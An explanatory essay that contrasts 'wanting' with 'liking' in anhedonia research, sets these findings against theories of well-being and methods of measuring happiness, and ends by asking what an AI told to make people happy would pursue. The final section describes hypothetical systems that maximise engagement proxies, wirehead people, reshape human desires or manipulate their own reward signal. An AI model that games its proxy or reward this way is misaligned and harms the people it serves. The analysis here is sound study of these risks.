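| Chance of payout | Easy task | Hard task, smallest prize | Hard task, largest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $0.12 | $0.15 | $0.52 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.62 | $2.15 |
| 88% | $0.88 | $1.09 | $3.78 |

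People play for 20 minutes, and the experimenters pay out two of their winning rounds, chosen at random. Hard rounds take about twice as long as easy ones, so someone who always chooses the hard task may run out of time before the best offers appear. The test deliberately has no obvious best strategy, because it is supposed to measure how much effort a reward is worth to someone.

Among the first 61 participants, who were not patients, those with higher anhedonia scores chose the hard task less often, especially when the prize was above $3.50 and the chance of winning was 50 per cent. Everyone completed at least 96 per cent of their rounds, so those who chose the hard task less often could still press fast enough.

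In *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder*, Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012) then gave the test to depressed patients. The patients were less willing than healthy people to work for rewards and made less use of the information about prizes and odds. Patients whose current episode had lasted longer did worse.

Later results are mixed. *A Transdiagnostic Study of Effort-Cost Decision-Making in Psychotic and Mood Disorders* (2024) found reduced effort in people with schizophrenia, but no difference between people with depression and healthy people. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* compared 52 people with a depression diagnosis to 27 without one and also found no difference between the groups. But in that study, people with more anhedonia or apathy were more deterred by physical effort. This suggests that the symptom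 matters more than the diagnosis, as one would expect if "depression" covers people with different problems.

*Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology*, a meta-analysis published in January 2026 by Pillny, Renz and colleagues, gives the best overall picture. They concluded that people with schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder often put less effort into getting rewards, but that the reasons differ between disorders. Some reasons concern thinking, and others concern how demanding the effort feels.

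The reduction may partly outlast the illness. In *Computational Phenotyping of Effort-Based Decision Making in Unmedicated Adults With Remitted Depression*, Kuhn, Palermo and colleagues (2025) tested 40 people who had recovered from depression and 68 who had never had it. The recovered group chose the hard task 25.6 per cent of the time and the others 31.9 per cent. But when the prize was large and very likely, the recovered group chose the hard task more often than the others did. The overall difference was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one analysis. If the difference is real, these people could still pursue rewards but needed larger, more likely ones before they would make the effort.

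A person may choose the easy task because they are tired, expect to fail or decide that a dollar or two isn't worth a sore finger, rather than because their "wanting" is weak. *Unwilling or unable?* criticises a study of chronic fatigue syndrome whose researchers concluded that patients preferred to avoid effort. The patients chose the hard task less often than healthy people, but they were also far less likely to complete it when they chose it. Fatigue is common in depression too, and Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) report in *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* that it affected choices between easy and demanding mental tasks. The effort task is therefore better evidence that some depressed people pursue less than of why they do.

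### How much enjoyment remains

Evidence from Parkinson's patients suggests that people can pursue rewards less without enjoying them less, so reduced pursuit can help distinguish the two kinds of anhedonia. These patients still rate sweet tastes normally, and Robinson and Berridge add that this is true even of those who are apathetic about sugar, milkshakes and other rewards.

*Hedonic Deficits in Parkinson's Disease* complicates this. The researchers expected Parkinson's patients to have less anticipatory pleasure than people with other movement disorders, but found instead that the patients enjoyed physical pleasures less. They point out that the disease also depletes serotonin and noradrenaline, so the loss of enjoyment need not be due to dopamine. Some of the comparison group had dystonia, which may itself involve a lack of dopamine, and this could have hidden a difference in anticipatory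 pleasure. The result may also differ from the milkshake finding because someone can enjoy a milkshake in the laboratory and still report enjoying physical pleasures less in general.

Treadway and Zald found four studies in which depressed and healthy people tasted sugar solutions of different strengths and rated how pleasant they were. The two groups gave similar ratings in all four. These tests are the closest human equivalent of the sugar tests on rats, but people vary a lot in how sensitive they are to taste, which could hide a modest loss of pleasure. Some studies using other pleasant things, such as pictures and films, found lower ratings among depressed people, but a larger number found no difference.

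Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026), in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, asked 52 depressed patients and 51 healthy people to rate how much they wanted and liked various snacks, first from pictures, then with the food in front of them, and again as they tasted it. When they had seen only pictures, the patients' wanting was about five points lower on a 100-point scale, but their liking was no different. Once the food was in front of them, the patients' wanting rose while that of the healthy people fell, and the gap closed. The groups also liked the snacks about equally when they ate them.

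The evidence for equal enjoyment is stronger here than the evidence for reduced wanting. Schulz and colleagues calculated that their data were about nine times more likely if patients' liking did not drop, relative to healthy people's, between the pictures and the food. The data were only about twice as likely if patients' wanting was lower at the picture stage than if it was not. The result also covers only snacks, and someone who enjoys a biscuit may still get no pleasure from a friend's visit.

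Schulz and colleagues also found a problem with a standard questionnaire for measuring the capacity for enjoyment. People with worse scores wanted the snacks less when shown pictures of them, but did not reliably like them less. The questionnaire asks people to remember or imagine pleasant situations, so a depressed person may underestimate how much she would enjoy them.

People with schizophrenia show a similar pattern. While experiencing pleasant things, they tend to rate them much as healthy people do, but they report less enjoyment when asked about past, future or hypothetical experiences. They also clearly put less effort into pursuing rewards. Blouzard, Pouchon and colleagues (2023), in *Effort-Cost Decision-making Among Individuals With Schizophrenia*, combined 20 studies with 1,503 participants and found a medium-sized reduction in this effort. But *Diminished general and sexual hedonic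 capacity in schizophrenia*, published in August 2026, reports a reduced capacity for pleasure, including sexual pleasure, so schizophrenia may reduce enjoyment of some rewards more than others.

Together, these studies make it likely that some people lose much of their drive but keep most of their enjoyment of simple things. They do not show that people with depression generally have normal levels of enjoyment.

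### Ines and Victor

Suppose neither Ines nor Victor suffers. Ines enjoys whatever comes to her but seeks nothing. Her sister brings her soup, puts on a record and drives her to the sea, and Ines loves all of it. When nobody comes, she sits in her chair, neither bored nor sad. Victor founds a school for deaf children, learns sign language and keeps in touch with his old friends. He achieves most of what he sets out to do but doesn't enjoy any of it, or even thinking about it.

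| Theory | Ines | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Does well | Gains nothing |
| Desire theory that counts whatever people pursue | Gains almost nothing | Does well |
| Desire theory that counts only genuine attraction | Does well | Gains nothing |
| Objective-list theory | Has pleasure, if it is on the list | Has achievement, knowledge and perhaps friendship |

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself. Consummatory anhedonia takes pleasure away, so on their view Victor's years at the school did him no more good than dreamless sleep. Many people will find this too harsh. This may be partly because they admire Victor or are thinking of the children, but neither shows that the school was good for him. Still, it is also natural to think that he has achieved something in his life that Ines hasn't, and a hedonist can't agree that this makes his life better for him.

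A desire theorist can agree if she treats what people pursue as what they desire, but she must then say the afternoon at the sea did Ines almost no good, because Ines never sought it. Heathwood's theory avoids this because it implies that Ines has a satisfied desire whenever she enjoys something. But he counts only desires that involve genuine attraction, and nothing about the school appeals to Victor, so Heathwood's theory has the same implications as hedonism for both of them.

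The theorist could instead count cognitive desires and exclude mere "wanting". Victor judged that the school was worth building and doesn't regret it, so he would benefit, unlike Parfit's addict. This works only if judging something worthwhile is enough for wanting it in the relevant sense, which Heathwood would deny.

An objective-list theorist can say that both lives lack something important, which seems right. But to say whose life is better, she has to decide how much achievement makes up for a lifetime without pleasure, and she can't work that out from the list alone. She must also decide whether Victor really has friendship if he never enjoys his friends' company.

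### Where the comparison breaks down

Ines does well only because her sister keeps turning up. Suppose each pleasure is worth 5 units. Ines gets 30 units a day from six pleasures when her sister visits, but only 5 from the one pleasure she has when left alone. Hedonists therefore have good reason to treat motivational anhedonia as a serious harm, even though they think reduced pursuit is not bad in itself. They also have reason to favour behavioural activation, a therapy in which people plan and carry out enjoyable activities. Schulz and colleagues think that helping patients reach rewards could work well if their enjoyment is intact, though they note that results so far have varied.

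Desire theories have a different difficulty, because someone who wants nothing cannot have frustrated desires. Suppose Ines recovers her drive and forms ten desires, each with a strength of 5, but satisfies only four. If we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones, her total is 20 − 30 = −10. It was about zero before, so a theory that measures well-being this way implies that recovery made her worse off. Pallies's view that failing to get what attracts us is not bad in itself avoids this result, since her total would then be 20, minus however bad her disappointment is for her.

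Unlike Ines, Klein's patients complained bitterly about having no desire, so they evidently wanted to want things, and that wish was frustrated every day. Hedonists can say this was bad for them because it was distressing, and desire theorists can say so because it was contrary to what they wanted.

Real people like Victor are harder to find. The studies of depression mostly concern people who enjoy more than they pursue. Some Parkinson's patients on medication develop compulsive urges, such as an urge to gamble, without matching pleasure, but these urges are very different from a lifelong project. If people lower their expectations when a reward disappoints them, someone who enjoyed nothing might gradually stop pursuing most things, unless he acted from duty or habit.

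A real Victor might also feel less displeasure than other people. Treadway and Zald cite a meta-analysis by Bylsma and colleagues in which depressed people reacted less strongly than healthy people to both pleasant and unpleasant things, though the effect was about twice as large for pleasant things. A hedonist comparing such a person with a healthy one would have to count the distress he was spared as well as the pleasure he missed.

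## Can happiness be measured from choices or brain signals?

To compare the lives of people like Ines and Victor, a hedonist has to know how much pleasure each life contains. Economists have usually inferred this from people's choices, and some neuroscientists have looked for a signal in the brain. But these methods may not measure happiness in the sense that matters to a hedonist, which is how good people feel.

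### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists call the value of an outcome its "utility", but they have used the word in two ways. *Back to Bentham?* (1997), by Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, calls these decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the value that a person's choices reveal. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is closer to what Bentham meant. If a woman takes the train when a flight would have cost the same and taken as long, the train had more decision utility for her, but it had more experienced utility only if she felt better on the train than she would have on the plane.

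The experienced utility of a whole journey is the sum of how the traveller feels from minute to minute. Twenty minutes at +3 and ten minutes at −1 come to 50. People do not remember experiences by adding up their moments in this way. In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and other colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

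An economist could treat this as a mistake that better information would correct. "Wanting" is a harder problem, as the steps from choice to happiness show:

1. If someone chooses one thing over another, she wants it more.
2. She wants it more because she expects to enjoy it more.
3. Her expectation is roughly right.
4. So the thing she chooses makes her happier.

Step 3 fails in the cold-water experiment. "Wanting" undermines step 2, because it can draw people to things regardless of what they expect. The man in the office kitchen already knows how little he enjoys crisps, so more information will not help.

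An observer also can't simply subtract the "wanting". Suppose, to simplify, that how strongly a snack attracts the man equals the pleasure he expects from it plus a burst of "wanting".

| | Expected pleasure | "Wanting" | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisps, if he enjoys them | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Crisps, if he hardly enjoys them | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Apple | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Either way he takes the crisps, and he might pay twice as much for them as for the apple. But if he hardly enjoys them, the apple would have made him happier.

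An economist could ask him to choose in the morning, before he sees the bag. His choice then should be a better guide to what he will enjoy, since "wanting" depends heavily on cues. But it still measures his cognitive desires, and people have cognitive desires for many things besides their own happiness, as Victor did when he founded his school. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) cites experimental evidence that people sometimes don't choose the option that will make them happiest.

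Many economists would accept all this. As Walasek and Brown explain, an economist can treat utility as a convenient way to describe consistent choices, without taking it to be a mental state. That position is coherent, but an economist who holds it can't then claim that people with more utility are happier.

### An exchange rate between juices

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain chooses between unlike goods by first converting them to amounts on a single scale. If researchers could read that scale, they might be able to measure how much pleasure an apple gives compared with a song.

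The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts and worked out the relative value of two juices from those choices. The following figures are invented to show the method.

| Offer | How often the monkey takes juice B |
|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | 0% |
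| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 15% |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | 50% |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | 90% |

The monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B, so the exchange rate is 1A = 3B. If a drop of B is worth 1 unit, two drops of A are worth 6, so the monkey should usually choose two drops of A over five drops of B, but not over seven.

While the monkeys chose, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory describes three groups of cells, which encode the value of one of the offers, the value of the chosen juice, and the identity of the chosen juice. At the exchange rate above, a cell that encodes chosen value should respond about equally to two drops of A and six of B. The value signals did not depend on the side on which a juice appeared or the movement the monkey made to get it.

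The exchange rate between rewards can change as they are consumed. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that some rewards lost value faster than others as monkeys consumed them. The monkeys' choices and the responses of their neurons changed accordingly.

Levy and Glimcher's *The root of all value* (2012) reviewed human brain-imaging studies and concluded that a few areas appear to encode value on a common scale. Their meta-analysis pointed mainly to part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe. Walasek and Brown describe one study in which activity there tracked the rate at which people traded money to see attractive faces.

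None of this measures pleasure. A monkey could trade at 1A = 3B whether it loves both juices or barely enjoys either, and it could "want" A three times as much while enjoying the two equally. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in people's ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects how much they will pay for foods in an auction, but notes that "subjective value" in economics refers to what someone chooses, not to conscious pleasantness.

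Goods that feel different can also share a single scale used for choosing between them. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls estimates that there may be about a hundred unlearned rewards and punishers, each able to produce a different type of feeling.

### Does the brain need a common scale to choose?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally uses such a scale even for choosing. A very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and someone who needs to travel can choose the car, without calculating what either is worth. For closer decisions, people often use shortcuts. For example, someone looking for a flat might compare two at a time and pick the one that is better in more respects. Suppose she ranks three flats as follows.

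| | Rent | Space | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Second | Worst |
| Flat B | Second | Worst | Best |
| Flat C | Worst | Best | Second |

Suppose someone compares flats on rent, space and location, two flats at a time, and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three. She picks A over B for its rent and space, B over C for its rent and location, and C over A for its space and location. Her rule is sensible, but no set of values for the three flats could produce these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

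Animals can also learn what to do without storing what each action is worth. In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learning system that strengthens successful actions may end up always choosing the third, with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Anyone who read those strengths as values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, though it earns as much as the third.

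Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people seem to have learned this way. Participants learned to pick the better of two options that sometimes gave rewards, and the better of two that sometimes gave punishments. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. They had apparently learned a preference within each pair and carried it over to a choice where it made them worse off.

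Hayden and Niv also question the recordings from monkeys. In one early study, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, which looks more like a comparison than a value. When a study uses only a few juices, a neuron that merely identifies one of them could also seem to track value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had tried. If neurons encode value on a common scale, they should respond to a new combination of two signals, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, as they do to a different signal promising 0.2 millilitres.

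Some findings count against these doubts. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, reported that the orbitofrontal cortex encoded a juice's value the same way whatever the alternative was. There is also evidence that the signals affect choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation of this area disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without changing the value of each offer. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices based on values they have experienced directly. So the signals could be real but play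 no part in many everyday decisions.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that Hayden and Niv look for value in the wrong place. The system that learned to choose the third action had to compare amounts of reward while learning, even if it kept no record of them. If it learned from both food and safety, it needed a common scale for the two. Similarly, people may adopt a shortcut for choosing flats because it has worked well before, in which case they valued the shortcut but not each flat.

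This is a good defence of the idea that the brain uses a common scale somewhere. It is less helpful for measuring value by scanning people as they choose, since Sripada accepts that the relevant number may not exist at that moment. He also defines the common currency by its role in decisions and does not explore its links with pleasure. Hayden and Niv note that value inferred from preference covers "wanting" but not "liking". So even if Sripada is right, a common currency would let researchers measure decision utility, but they would still need another way to measure happiness.

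### Expecting juice and drinking it

Researchers can look for that other measure by comparing brain activity before and after a reward arrives. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, Sambuco and Versace (2026) scanned 23 people as they looked at pictures, some of them of food. A coloured frame showed whether a food picture came with a chance of orange juice. If it did, people had ten seconds to say whether they wanted some, and those who accepted received about 0.65 millilitres through a mouthpiece.

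On average, people accepted the juice 56.5 per cent of the time. Sambuco and Versace compared brain activity when people accepted the juice with activity when they declined it, using the 19 people who did both. The table gives the size of the difference. Researchers usually count 0.8 as large.

| | While seeing the picture | When the juice came or didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | 1.59 | No significant difference |
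| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 0.90 | 1.11 |

Sambuco and Versace consider this pattern consistent with the distinction between "wanting" and "liking". But they caution that they did not ask people how much they enjoyed the juice. Their interpretation of the prefrontal signal as "liking" therefore relies on earlier studies that linked prefrontal activity to ratings of pleasantness.

This caution matters because people who receive juice also taste it, swallow it and get what they asked for. To show that the signal measures enjoyment, researchers would need to compare sips that people enjoy with sips that they don't, for example by giving them the same juice until they are tired of it. The prefrontal area was also active before any juice arrived, so its activity alone cannot show whether someone is enjoying a drink or looking forward to one. The accumbens may still play a part in enjoyment,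 even though its activity showed no difference when juice arrived, because in rats it contains a hedonic hotspot too small for an ordinary scan to pick out.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Robb Rutledge and colleagues started from what people say about how they feel. In *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014), they had people choose repeatedly between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were at that moment. They then looked for an equation that would predict the answers:

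happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

*t* is the present round, and *j* runs over the rounds so far. CR is a sure amount the person accepted, EV is the average payout of a gamble she accepted, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's actual payout minus that average. A term is zero in rounds where it doesn't apply. The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* measure how strongly each term affects her happiness, and *w₀* is her baseline happiness. γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less. If γ is 0.5, a win has half its original effect one round later and a quarter after two.

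Invented weights of 1 for expectations and 2 for prediction errors show how this works for a gamble that pays £10 or nothing.

| Chance of winning | Expected payout | Effect of winning | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £2 | 2 + (2 × 8) = +18 | 2 − (2 × 2) = −2 |
| 50% | £5 | 5 + (2 × 5) = +15 | 5 − (2 × 5) = −5 |
| 80% | £8 | 8 + (2 × 2) = +12 | 8 − (2 × 8) = −8 |

The same £10 brings more happiness when the person did not expect it, but only because prediction errors have a larger weight than expectations, as they did in Rutledge and colleagues' data. If both weights were 1, every win would add 10 and every loss nothing, so happiness would depend only on the amount won. Averaged over wins and losses, the three gambles add 2, 5 and 8, so better odds still make people happier overall, and the model doesn't imply that people should seek out poor ones.

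The equation explains why people's happiness in the game depended on recent expectations and surprises rather than on how much they had earned in total. Rutledge and colleagues confirmed the result in 18,420 people and found that the same quantities accounted for activity in the striatum.

The model leaves out most of what makes people happy or unhappy. It describes small ups and downs during a game, and everything else, such as a good marriage or chronic pain, goes into the baseline *w₀*. It also has no term for how a reward feels, separate from its size and how expected it was. For two equally unexpected drinks of equal value, the model would predict the same effect on happiness, even if one was delicious and the other was merely "wanted".

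The equation also predicts ratings of happiness, so researchers have to trust those ratings before they can use it. Someone might rate herself happier after a surprise win partly because she is excited and eager to play again. A match with activity in the striatum does not rule this out, because that region is also involved in "wanting" and learning.

### Comparing pleasures within one person

To find out whether a woman gets more pleasure from a concert than from lemonade, researchers would need a signal that rises with her enjoyment of each. Such a signal is possible only if the two pleasures have enough in common in the brain. Researchers would have to check it against what she says about her enjoyment while listening or drinking, since her choices would test only decision utility. The signal should also stay the same when her pleasure doesn't change but something else does. If a drug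 made her crave lemonade more but enjoy it no more, a signal that the drug raised while she drank would be tracking something other than pleasure.

The signal would have to mean the same thing on different occasions, and the signals from some neurons do not. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes monkey neurons whose response to an offer depends on the range of offers available. If such a neuron fires between 0 and 20 times a second and offers range from 0 to 2 drops, it fires 10 times a second for one drop. When offers range up to 10 drops, it fires only twice a second for the same drop. The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so the brain evidently corrects for it somewhere. A researcher who compared only the firing rates would wrongly conclude that the drop had lost four-fifths of its value.

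Even a reliable signal might show only which of two pleasures is greater. Suppose lemonade scores 2 and the concert 4. If the scores measure amounts of pleasure, two lemonades equal one concert. But if researchers know only that a higher score means more pleasure, they could just as well square the scores. Lemonade would then score 4 and the concert 16, and four lemonades would equal one concert. Hedonists add pleasures up, so they need to know that equal differences in the signal mean equal differences in pleasure.

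Researchers also need a true zero, where the woman feels neither good nor bad. Without one, they could not tell whether a dull afternoon made her life slightly better or slightly worse. If pleasure and displeasure depend on partly separate systems, researchers may have to measure each one and find a way to weigh them against each other.

Walasek and Brown doubt that any such scale exists. They cite studies in which people's reports of their well-being have at least three distinguishable components, though these share a common statistical core. They also note that income predicts satisfaction with life but not how happy people feel. A hedonist can reply that only the feeling matters and that satisfaction with life is a judgement rather than a feeling. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the feeling varies along a single scale.

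### Comparing different people

Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century economist, imagined a science of "hedonimetry" that would measure pleasure. Walasek and Brown point out that he assumed all pleasures are comparable, including those of different people. Even if one person's pleasures met every condition for being compared with each other, that would not show that they can be compared with someone else's.

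Suppose Ann rates a concert 8 out of 10 and Ben rates it 6. Ann may have enjoyed it more, or Ben may save high numbers for the best evenings of his life. Brain scans leave the same uncertainty if researchers calibrate each person's signal against that person's own ratings. If all of Ben's pleasures and displeasures were doubled, every comparison within his life would stay the same, and so would the choices and ratings that depend on those comparisons.

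Comparing the raw signals alone is no better, because scanners detect changes in blood flow, which can differ between people for reasons unrelated to pleasure. Researchers would need to know which brain activity causes or constitutes the feeling, and measure that activity in the same units in everyone. They would still have to assume that the same activity feels equally good in different people.

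That assumption is reasonable for people with similar brains. People already rely on something like it when they judge that a friend with kidney stones feels worse than a friend eating ice cream. It is less secure for small differences, or for people whose brains work differently. If a depressed patient rates a snack 50 and a healthy person rates it 60, the patient may feel less pleasure or may give the same pleasure a lower rating. A brain measure could help determine which is true only if researchers had first shown that depression does not change how the signal relates to the feeling.

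## What would an AI told to make people happy pursue?

Researchers do not yet have a brain signal or rating scale that reliably measures how happy people are. An AI told to make people happy would therefore have to pursue a happiness proxy, something measurable that stands in for happiness, such as clicks, smiles or ratings. A rough proxy may do little harm if the system has little influence over people, but a more powerful system will find whatever raises its proxy most, and that could be something that makes nobody happier.

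### What each proxy tracks

| Proxy | What it mainly tracks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and time spent | "Wanting", habit and cognitive desire | People carry on with things they don't enjoy |
| Smiles | "Liking" | People also smile to be polite or to copy a face |
| Ratings | People's judgements of their felt pleasure | People misremember, or use the scale differently |
| Brain activity | "Wanting" or "liking", depending on the place and the moment | A region may respond to the prospect of a reward |
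| Considered approval | Judgement about what was worthwhile | People approve of things that gave them little pleasure |

None of these proxies measures felt pleasure directly. Ratings come closest, if people give them during the experience, while choices reveal only decision utility. The man in the office kitchen finishes the crisps without smiling, rates them 3 out of 10 and later regrets eating them. A system would order him more crisps if it counted empty bags, but none if it asked him the next morning.

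### Three ways to fill an evening

Suppose an AI assistant chooses how a woman spends her free evenings. It can offer her a feed of short videos (A), a comedy film (B) or violin practice (C). The scores are invented.

| Item | "Wanting" | Enjoyment | Approval a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short videos | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B: comedy | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| C: violin practice | 3 | 5 | 9 |

An assistant that maximises "wanting" gives her the videos every night. One that maximises enjoyment gives her comedies, and one that maximises approval gives her the violin. The designers of all three could sincerely say they had told their system to make her happy.

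Hedonists would choose the comedy. Desire theorists who count every urge would choose the videos, while those who count only considered preferences would choose the violin.

The harm depends on how much control the assistant has over her evenings. If it divides them equally, she averages 5.3 on every measure. The next table shows what happens as an assistant that maximises "wanting" gains more control.

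| Share of evenings (A / B / C) | "Wanting" | Enjoyment | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 6.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 100% / 0 / 0 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The gap between "wanting" and enjoyment grows from 0 to 2.4 and then to 6. It could grow further if the assistant could make its own videos, because the assistant might make one that scores 15 for "wanting" and 1 for enjoyment.

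Stronger optimisation does not always have this effect. If the things she "wanted" most were also the things she enjoyed most, it would make her happier. A designer who tested the proxy on ordinary meals, where "wanting" and enjoyment usually go together, might find that it worked well. The proxy would begin to fail when the system found options unlike those in the test.

### Wireheading

A system that could act directly on the brain could wirehead people instead of showing them videos. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system instead of doing anything rewarding. Writers on AI also use the word for a machine that takes control of its own reward signal. Heath's patient B-19 kept pressing his button with little sign of enjoyment, so wireheading may not make people as happy as one might expect. A system that treated such presses as evidence of pleasure might put an electrode in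 everyone's brain and produce mostly craving.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used Berridge's research to argue that no simple instruction to make people happy is safe. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that has almost unlimited power and does exactly what it is told. If it is told to maximise pleasure, defined as the "gloss" that hedonic hotspots add to a sensation, it might alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground produces as much gloss as possible. If pleasure is defined as any reward signal, the genie might fill the world with tiny digital minds, each running its signal at the highest possible number.

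Telling an AI to satisfy human desires would be no better. People's preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person can mean frustrating another. Muehlhauser and Helm think it might be easier for a powerful machine to change what people want than to give them what they want now, for example by making everyone desire only to lie quietly on the ground.

The neuroscience makes some of these outcomes worse than Muehlhauser and Helm describe. A hotspot can increase "liking" that nobody feels, so a genie that maximised hotspot activity would have no reason to keep people conscious, and could leave everyone unconscious like the anaesthetised patient with sugar water on her tongue. Similarly, a digital mind with a very high reward signal might feel nothing.

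Muehlhauser and Helm also say that the dopamine system implements human desire, citing both Schroeder and Berridge. But Schroeder connects dopamine with reward learning and Berridge connects it with "wanting", so the genie would pursue different things depending on which account it followed. On Berridge's account, a machine that maximised satisfied "wants" could give everyone a craving for a harmless injection and a lifetime's supply of it, as in Parfit's example of the addict.

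Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of worlds full of maximised pleasure to suggest that we value other things too. A hedonist could reply that we dislike these worlds because we doubt that anyone in them feels pleasure. This is a good reply about the digital minds, but it is less convincing about people who lie on the ground and really feel wonderful, because many of us would still not want that life. The hedonist would have to add that what we want is a poor guide to what is good for us.

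### When "pleasure" drops out of the machine's model

The genie never revises its understanding of what it is maximising, but a system that keeps learning might discover that the world doesn't contain the thing its goal describes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If the agent replaces its model with a better one that lacks the things its goal refers to, it can't tell which outcomes count as success.

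In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, so it needs a new definition of its goal.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal by matching states in the agent's old and new models. His method looks for the match that makes the two models most alike in what the agent's actions do and what the agent observes. He tested it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The method matched the old ends with the new ends almost perfectly, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

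De Blanc does not discuss pleasure, but an AI told to "maximise pleasure" could face the same crisis. Suppose its old model contains a single state called pleasure, which makes people smile, give high ratings and come back for more. The AI then learns what neuroscientists have learned about reward. If its new model still has a single state that counts as pleasure, translating the goal is as easy as in the corridor. But the new model may instead have several states with some claim to be pleasure, or none.

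This example uses invented scores to illustrate how a split could go wrong. Each score is the probability that a state in the new model counts as the old "pleasure", so the AI will try to bring about the states with the highest scores.

| State in the new model | If the old model predicted mainly ratings | If it predicted mainly pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Wanting" with enjoyment | 1 | 1 |
| "Wanting" alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
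| Enjoyment alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An AI that had learned about people mainly from their clicks would have the second set of scores. It would choose to make people crave something they don't enjoy over letting them enjoy something without craving it. De Blanc's method would have worked as intended, because it preserves the old model's predictions. But the old state may have been valuable for different reasons than those that made it useful for prediction.

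De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He also considers defining the goal by what the agent perceives, such as an incoming reward signal, which would avoid the crisis. He rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the builders care about, and the agent may manipulate it.

### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

No existing system has the genie's powers, but social media companies already use software that selects posts to increase engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models a company that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

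In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The average item is worth *v* to the reflective side, and the user's next-best activity is worth *W*. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the item hooks the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The average session then works out as follows:

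items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wants to see. The second covers the items she keeps viewing after she has had enough, and she loses *W* on each of these. If *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, she wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
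|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As the company makes its content more moreish, the user's sessions get longer until she abruptly leaves for good. The company's figures are best just before that point, when she gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness changes.

The company could also have reached ten items by making content that held the user's real interest for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 0.9, she views ten items and gains 10. Someone looking only at session length couldn't tell this success from the failure in the table.

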